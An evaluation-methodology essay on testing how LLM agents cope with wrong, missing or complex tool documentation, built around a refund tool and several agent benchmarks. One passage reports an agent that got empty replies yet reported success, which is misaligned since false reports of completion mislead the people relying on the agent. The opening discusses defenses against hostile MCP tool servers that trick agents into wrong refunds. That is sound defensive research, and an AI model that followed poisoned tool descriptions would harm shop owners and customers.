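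**Limited permissions.** The attacks in MCPTox work through tools the agent already has, so restricting a new, unknown tool isn't enough. The shop also has to restrict the refund tool, for instance by letting it pay only the original customer and never more than the original payment. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) recommends similar guards on the server, including lists of permitted values and a log of every call's arguments. Attacks that stay within the limits still succeed, such as a full refund to a customer who asked for half.

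A client can also refuse to let two servers offer tools with the same name. One framework, Pydantic AI, does this for reasons unrelated to security, and attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time. The rule has no effect on a hostile tool with a unique name.

Asking a person to confirm a call before it moves money is the last chance to stop a bad one. Confirmation works best against actions nobody asked for, such as a refund when the user asked about the weather. It works less well when a requested call has one wrong argument, and someone who approves dozens of refunds a day may stop reading the confirmation prompts.

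A confirmation question written by the server can expose an honest mistake about units, but a hostile server can show "Refund $25?" and then refund a different amount. The client should therefore write the question itself, using the call it is about to send and the shop's own record of the payment.

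## Testing whether an agent is robust to documentation errors

If an agent completes a refund even though the documentation gives the wrong argument name, it may have noticed the error, or ignored the documentation and written the call from memory. An agent that ignores documentation will fail when its memory is outdated, even if the documentation is correct. To tell these two cases apart, a tester has to run the same task under several conditions, changing one thing at a time.

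### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the shop has kept two releases of its refund server. The old one uses the argument name `payment_id`, which the model knows from its training, and the new one uses `charge_id`. The tester can start either release and show the agent either page, while the task stays the same, for example to refund $25 for a broken lamp:

| Server | Page | Is the page correct? | Is model memory correct? |
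|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Yes | Yes |
| Old | New | No | Yes |
| New | Old | No | No |
| New | New | Yes | No |

Two rows with the same server have the same deployed interface and differ only in the page. A shop can end up with a new page for an old server when it updates the page and then has to go back to the previous release. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes how an ordinary rollback can send a call to a different release from the one the agent wrote it for.

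The tester should also run the task without any documentation, to check what the model remembers about the tool. The first call is the best evidence of this, because later calls may reflect what the agent learned from error messages. The tester can add a condition with an invented tool, so that the model has no memory of the interface.

Renaming an argument usually causes a reported error, so testing for silent failures requires a change that leaves the old call valid. GitHub's MCP server made such a change to its tool for creating repositories. If a call doesn't specify whether the repository should be private, version 1.3.0 makes it public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. If a user asks for a public repository and the agent relies on the old default, version 1.4.0 will create a private one without reporting an error.

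No agent can reliably pass if nothing in the test reveals the error. The tester should therefore supply the evidence the agent would have in deployment, such as the server's real error messages, a changelog or a lookup tool, and run a script to confirm that this evidence leads to the right result.

The page used as the correct version also needs checking. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) found that some schemas in StableToolBench, a widely used benchmark, omit required arguments, include unsupported ones or give the wrong types. If a test treated such a schema as correct, an agent that sensibly ignored it would lose points for false rejection.

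The test should use tools and kinds of change that are new to the agent. In ToolQA-D, the test changes differed from the training changes mainly in their names, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can handle a new kind of change. A tester could, for example, keep all changes of unit or default value out of the training data and use them only in the test.

The wrong page must also matter to the task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) applied its schema changes to tools that the reference solution calls, but the fault took effect in only 74% of those trials because agents didn't always call the tool. The study excluded the other trials from its analysis. This avoids counting irrelevant successes, but it can distort comparisons between agents, because the trials that remain depend on each agent's behaviour. If an agent distrusts a false page and succeeds with another tool, for example,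 that success is excluded. Reporting the results both with and without these trials is safer.

The test must also give every agent the same number of attempts, since one with unlimited calls might find `charge_id` by guessing. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) sets explicit limits on steps, calls and retries, and replays the same faults for every agent.

### Scoring the final state

A refund call in the wrong unit may match the reference answer exactly, so the test should check what happened to the payment.

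*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for copies of four office services (Box, Slack, Linear and Google Calendar). Its software records the service's database before and after the agent works on a task, then compares the difference with a list of expected changes. Any other change, apart from listed exceptions such as timestamps, sets the score to zero. An agent that makes eight of ten required changes but also deletes something unrelated therefore scores zero. For the refund task, the expected change is one $25 refund to the right customer. A duplicate refund, sent because the first call timed out, would fail.

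Checking only whether the agent completed the task can miss errors. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports that corrupted values spread to later steps in about one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and that about two thirds of those episodes still passed.

The test also needs tasks in which following the wrong documentation leads to a wrong result. For example, if an altered tool description tells the agent to refund the full payment, at least one test customer has to ask for a partial refund. If every customer wants a full refund, an agent that obeys the description gets a perfect score.

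*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite and tested programs meant to work on the new versions. Checks with typical inputs passed 41.0% of the wrong programs. Adding one input written to reveal the change in the release note reduced this to 6.5%.

Those programs were combinations of fragments the researchers had prepared. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input was less effective for the stronger model. Among programs that ran without errors, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but its mistakes were harder to catch, so one well-chosen test case may not be enough for a strong agent.

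### What to measure

The final state determines whether the agent succeeded, and the log of its calls helps explain why. Together they give four measures:

- *Acceptance of correct documents* is the share of trials with a correct page in which the agent acts on the page.
- *False rejection* is the share of those trials in which it discards the page.
- *Rejection of false documents* is the share of trials with a false page in which the agent does not act on the false statement.
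- *Recovery rate* is the share of trials that end in the right final state, among those in which the agent did act on a false statement.

Suppose an agent sees 100 false pages. It rejects 40 and completes the task in 28 of these cases. It acts on the other 60, and in 32 of these cases it finds the mistake in time and completes the task. Its rejection rate is 40%, its recovery rate is 53%, and its success rate on false pages is 60%.

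An agent that stops and asks a person has neither completed the task nor caused damage, so evaluators should count these cases separately. Otherwise, an agent that always asks would appear to reject every false page.

Recovery rates should also be calculated separately for failures that return an error and for silent failures, because an average would hide an agent's weakness on the silent ones. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted a faulty call partway through a task and measured how often the agent still finished it. A wrong argument name lowered Qwen2.5-72B's completion rate by 2.2 percentage points, and a wrong argument value lowered it by 13.0. A server usually rejects an unknown name, but it may accept a wrong value and return a plausible reply.

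### When distrust pays off

Making an agent robust to false pages can make it succeed less often with correct ones. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common false pages are, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Agent A always follows the page, so it succeeds on every correct page and fails on every false one. Agent B succeeds on 60% of false pages but fails on 8% of correct ones. Let $f$ be the share of pages that are false. The success rates are

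$$S_A = 1-f, \qquad S_B = 0.92(1-f) + 0.60f$$

B does better when

$$0.92(1-f) + 0.60f > 1-f$$

$$0.60f > 0.08(1-f)$$

$$f > \frac{0.08}{0.68} \approx 11.8\%$$

So far every failure costs the same. Now suppose that a failure on a false page costs $k$ times as much as a failure on a correct one, for example because a wrong refund is worse than a delayed one. The expected costs are

$$C_A = kf, \qquad C_B = 0.08(1-f) + 0.40kf$$

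and B is cheaper when

$$f > \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.60k}$$

With $k=10$, the threshold falls to $0.08/6.08$, or about 1.3%.

Shi and colleagues found inconsistent descriptions for about a tenth of tools. If a tenth of the pages the agent uses were false in a way that breaks the task, A would be slightly better at equal costs, and B would be far better at ten times the cost. The real share of such pages is probably lower, since many inconsistencies do no harm.

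The share of false pages in a benchmark can determine whether A or B ranks higher. If half of the pages are false, B scores 76% and A scores 50%. If only 2% are false, A scores 98.0% and B scores 91.4%. Testers should therefore report success rates on correct and false pages separately, so that readers can apply their own value of $f$.

The threshold also depends heavily on B's failure rate on correct pages. Eight failures in 100 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% for that rate, so the equal-cost threshold could be anywhere from 6% to 20%. Measuring the rate to within two percentage points would take about 700 trials with correct pages.

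### When the documentation is wrong

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, introduced ToolBench-X, one of the few benchmarks in which the documentation itself can be wrong. It has 1,106 tasks, most of which involve four tools and ask for a single value, such as a date or a total. The researchers started with working tools and had a language model add one of five kinds of fault to each task:

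- *Specification drift:* the tool differs from its documentation, for example in a field's name, type or unit.
- *Invocation error:* the software between the agent and the tool drops or changes an argument.
- *Execution failure:* a valid call times out or crashes.
- *Output drift:* the reply contains the right value in an unexpected format.
- *Cross-source conflict:* several tools return incomplete or contradictory information.

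They confirmed automatically that each task was still solvable, and people reviewed the results. The scores below are percentages of right answers. They include five of the twelve models tested:

| | Specification drift | Invocation error | Execution failure | Output drift | Conflict | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 28.3 | 35.8 | 72.7 | 35.0 | 45.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 46.8 | 35.3 | 45.7 | 75.0 | 46.0 | 51.3 |
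| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 65.5 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8 | 24.9 | 29.1 | 52.7 | 30.0 | 35.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 29.8 | 12.7 | 17.7 | 33.0 | 13.7 | 21.2 |
| Average of all twelve | 42.3 | 26.0 | 32.6 | 58.1 | 31.9 | 38.8 |

GPT-5.4 scores highest under specification drift. The percentages in that column are consistent with 141 tasks, so its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is nine tasks and could be due to chance.

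These scores don't show how much harm the wrong documentation did. If GPT-5.4 would have solved 95% of the same tasks without the fault, the drift lowered its score by 43 points, but if it would have solved 60%, the drift lowered it by only 8. The columns aren't directly comparable either, because the researchers chose a fault that suited each task, and the tasks with output drift may be easier.

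Tian and colleagues ran a fault-free baseline, but only for five models on a sample of 200 tasks. The models scored about 35 to 50 points higher without the faults, so most of the difficulty on ToolBench-X comes from the faults. The share due to specification drift is unknown because they don't split the results by type of fault.

On the same 200 tasks, the researchers gave agents a hint about what was wrong with the tools after they failed. The hints raised scores by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while ten more rounds without a hint raised them by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 77.5% with hints and 53.5% with extra rounds. The researchers conclude that agents mainly fail to diagnose the problem and can often solve it once they know what it is.

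That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the value of the hint. The instructions printed in the paper allow at most one retry of a failed tool when there is no hint, so agents with hints may have had more freedom to retry as well as more information. A deployed agent also gets no notice that it has failed unless the server returns a useful error message.

Every task in ToolBench-X's main test contains a fault, so the test can't measure false rejection. An agent trained to distrust all documentation could do well on it. To check for this, a tester would also have to run the trained agent on the fault-free versions and compare its results with those of the untrained agent.

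### When the documentation is missing

Xiong and colleagues tested a milder problem in 2025. They selected 212 test cases with working tools from ToolBench, had GPT-4 write complete documentation, and then removed parts of it. Averaging the completion rates of their nine models gives:

| Documentation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 60.0% |
| Without descriptions of what the tools do | 58.0% |
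| Without descriptions of the parameters | 56.1% |
| Without either | 55.1% |

Removing the parameter descriptions usually lowered scores more than removing the tool descriptions, probably because an agent can often guess a tool's purpose from its parameters but can't guess which values those parameters accept. With both kinds of description removed, GPT-4o's score fell from 64.9% to 62.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 62.0% to 56.9%.

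The tools kept their names throughout, and names carry much of the information. A model can guess what `create_refund` does without a description. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes this help too. Its 28 simulated system tools have random names such as `fn_efc8`, and the agent gets no documentation. The agent learns which arguments a tool takes from the error message after a wrong call, and what the tool does from its responses.

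Each episode contains five tasks in a row, and an agent completes it only by solving all five. The researchers ran 20 episodes per condition, and the table shows the share completed:

| | Normal names | Random names | Random names that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% |
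| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% |

In the last column, a quarter of the names move to different tools between tasks, so what the agent learned earlier in the episode becomes outdated. An old name may still work but run a different tool, which resembles a silent failure.

Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode here, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about a third, so scores from older models may underestimate what current agents can do. But Claude Sonnet 5 still called a tool name as if it had its old meaning 2.33 times per task, which could be costly with a payment tool.

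The models also recovered inefficiently. The names change places in a cycle, so an agent that recognises the tool behind a name can next try that tool's previous name. If its notes are complete, it finds the tool it needs with at most six extra calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried the previous name within three actions only 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% by chance, and usually searched through the tools instead. When names changed, more reasoning effort raised its completion rate from 10% to 90%, but mainly by making it search more persistently.

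When the researchers added random timeouts and deadlines to the changing names, average completion fell to 3%. Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes in that condition, although it solved 2.85 of the five tasks on average. An agent that recovers well from changes alone may therefore fail when it also has to work out whether an error is temporary.

### When the documentation is right but complex

Correct documentation can still be hard to follow. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) introduces WildAGTEval, which has 86 functions and about 34,000 tokens of documentation. It adds complications such as special formats and similarly named functions, and compares each with a version without it. For example, a delivery-tracking tool may require `UPS-16`, but an agent that ignores the format rule sends `16`.

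Averaged over ten models, special formats lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 58.5%, and similar functions lowered it from 48.0% to 43.4%. Irrelevant material in the tools' replies, such as sponsored results, did more damage, lowering accuracy from 59.8% to 47.0%. (The paper reports this as a loss of 27.3%, apparently because it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the loss is 21.4%.)

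These are good paired comparisons, but they measure whether the agent's calls match reference calls. They also give the agent a correct history at each step, so early mistakes can't affect later ones. WildAGTEval includes descriptions that leave out a unit, much like an incomplete refund page, but has no separate score for them.

### Whether correct documentation helps

Agent-Diff compares agents given correct documentation with agents given none. It runs its 224 tasks under three conditions: no documentation, documentation for the service needed, and documentation for all four services, three of which are distractors.

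Across nine models, the relevant documentation raised the share of fully completed tasks by 7.0 percentage points. A score that gives credit for partly completed tasks rose by 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

Documentation helped most when the models hadn't seen it in training. Box introduced a set of functions called Hubs in July 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended. Documentation raised the partial-credit score by 19.0 points on the 13 tasks with Hubs, but by 3.4 points on the 35 other Box tasks. Tests that use only well-known tools may therefore measure a model's recall of its training data more than its ability to use documentation.

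In one of the Hub tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 without documentation tried a different Box feature, got empty replies and reported success anyway. With the documentation page, it completed the task. A test that relied on the agent's own report would have counted both runs as successes.

Correct documentation didn't help everywhere. On the calendar tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.9 points lower with the relevant pages than without them. False rejection might explain the drop, but so might the longer prompt. A few large losses can also occur by chance among 36 combinations of model and service. Pysklo and colleagues don't report how often an agent discarded a correct instruction. On the Linear tasks, providing the relevant pages raised the average score by 1.7 points, while providing all four sets of pages together lowered it by 4.0, which suggests that the irrelevant pages did some harm.

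| Test | State of the documentation | Effect on the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench-X | Wrong in some tasks, with other faults elsewhere | −35 to −50 for all faults together |
| Xiong and colleagues | Descriptions missing, names kept | −4.9 |
| ScrambleToolBench | Descriptions and meaningful names missing | −61 |
| WildAGTEval | Correct but complex | −7.8 for formats, −4.6 for similar functions |
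| Agent-Diff | Correct, compared with none | +7.0 completed tasks |

The tests use different models and scoring methods, so only large differences between their results mean much. Models cope fairly well without descriptions if the names make sense. The effect of false documentation is harder to assess because ToolBench-X doesn't separate it from the effects of other faults. None of the five tests pairs a false page with a correct memory, as the second row of the refund test does, so they can't measure whether an agent relies on its memory over the page when it should.

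### How realistic the changes are

Researchers usually invent the changes in these tests. Renames are the best-known kind, and they seem realistic for updates that break old calls. *Web API Fragility* (2014) cites five case studies by Dig and Johnson in which over 80% of the breaking changes were refactorings, which are changes to the code's structure that are not supposed to change what it does.

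Most updates may not break anything, though. *Continuous API Evolution in Heterogenous Enterprise Software Systems* (2021) cites a study by Fokaefs and others that found public web services mostly made compatible changes, such as adding fields. These are older studies of ordinary software, but MCP servers also change this way. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared successive releases of MCP servers and found 580 changes to tool schemas that left every old call valid.

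An outdated page is often harmless when the tool's update is backward compatible. If the refund tool gains an optional `note` argument, an agent with last year's page can still issue a correct refund. If a test included only harmful changes, an agent could score well by rejecting every outdated page, which would often be a mistake in real use. Testers should also include compatible updates and check that the agent keeps working.

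Compatible updates aren't always safe, however. In *SchemaCaps*, 84 of the 580 changes also gave an agent more power, for example through new arguments for local file paths. Most of these came from two packages, so the share could be quite different in another sample.

Synthetic tests tend to leave out changes in a tool's meaning. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested SchemaShield-Lite, they deliberately kept each tool's meaning fixed, so their tests exclude changes like the switch from dollars to cents. Real software does change in such ways, as GitHub's new default shows. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* reports that an older release of DBHub, a database server, let a call change data in read-only mode, while a later release rejects the same call. *Accepted but Wrong* points out that Python's newer, more accurate `sum()` can return totals that no longer match those in a shop's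 stored accounts.

Real updates also combine several changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined versions of 515 MCP servers, and one of the update patterns it lists combines a new optional argument with a reworded tool description. An agent might use the new wording as a clue to the new argument, and a test that changes one detail at a time would miss this. ScrambleToolBench's changes are even less realistic, since a real server is unlikely to swap the names of seven tools in a cycle. They are useful for studying how agents search, but not for predicting how often an agent will fail in a shop.

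Invented errors can also be easier to detect than real ones. *Outcome Monitors* copied errors from reports of real incidents and used them to test a program that checks tools' replies. The program caught 25 of 30 errors that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers in fixed fields, but only 6 of 27 errors hidden in plausible text.

Testers can avoid much of this problem by using real releases. They can run the newer version of a server in a sandbox and give the agent the older version's page, as in the refund test. A random sample of updates helps them estimate how often stale pages cause harm ($f$ in the break-even calculation). The sample will probably contain few silent changes, so testers who want a reliable recovery rate should search changelogs for more and report those results separately.
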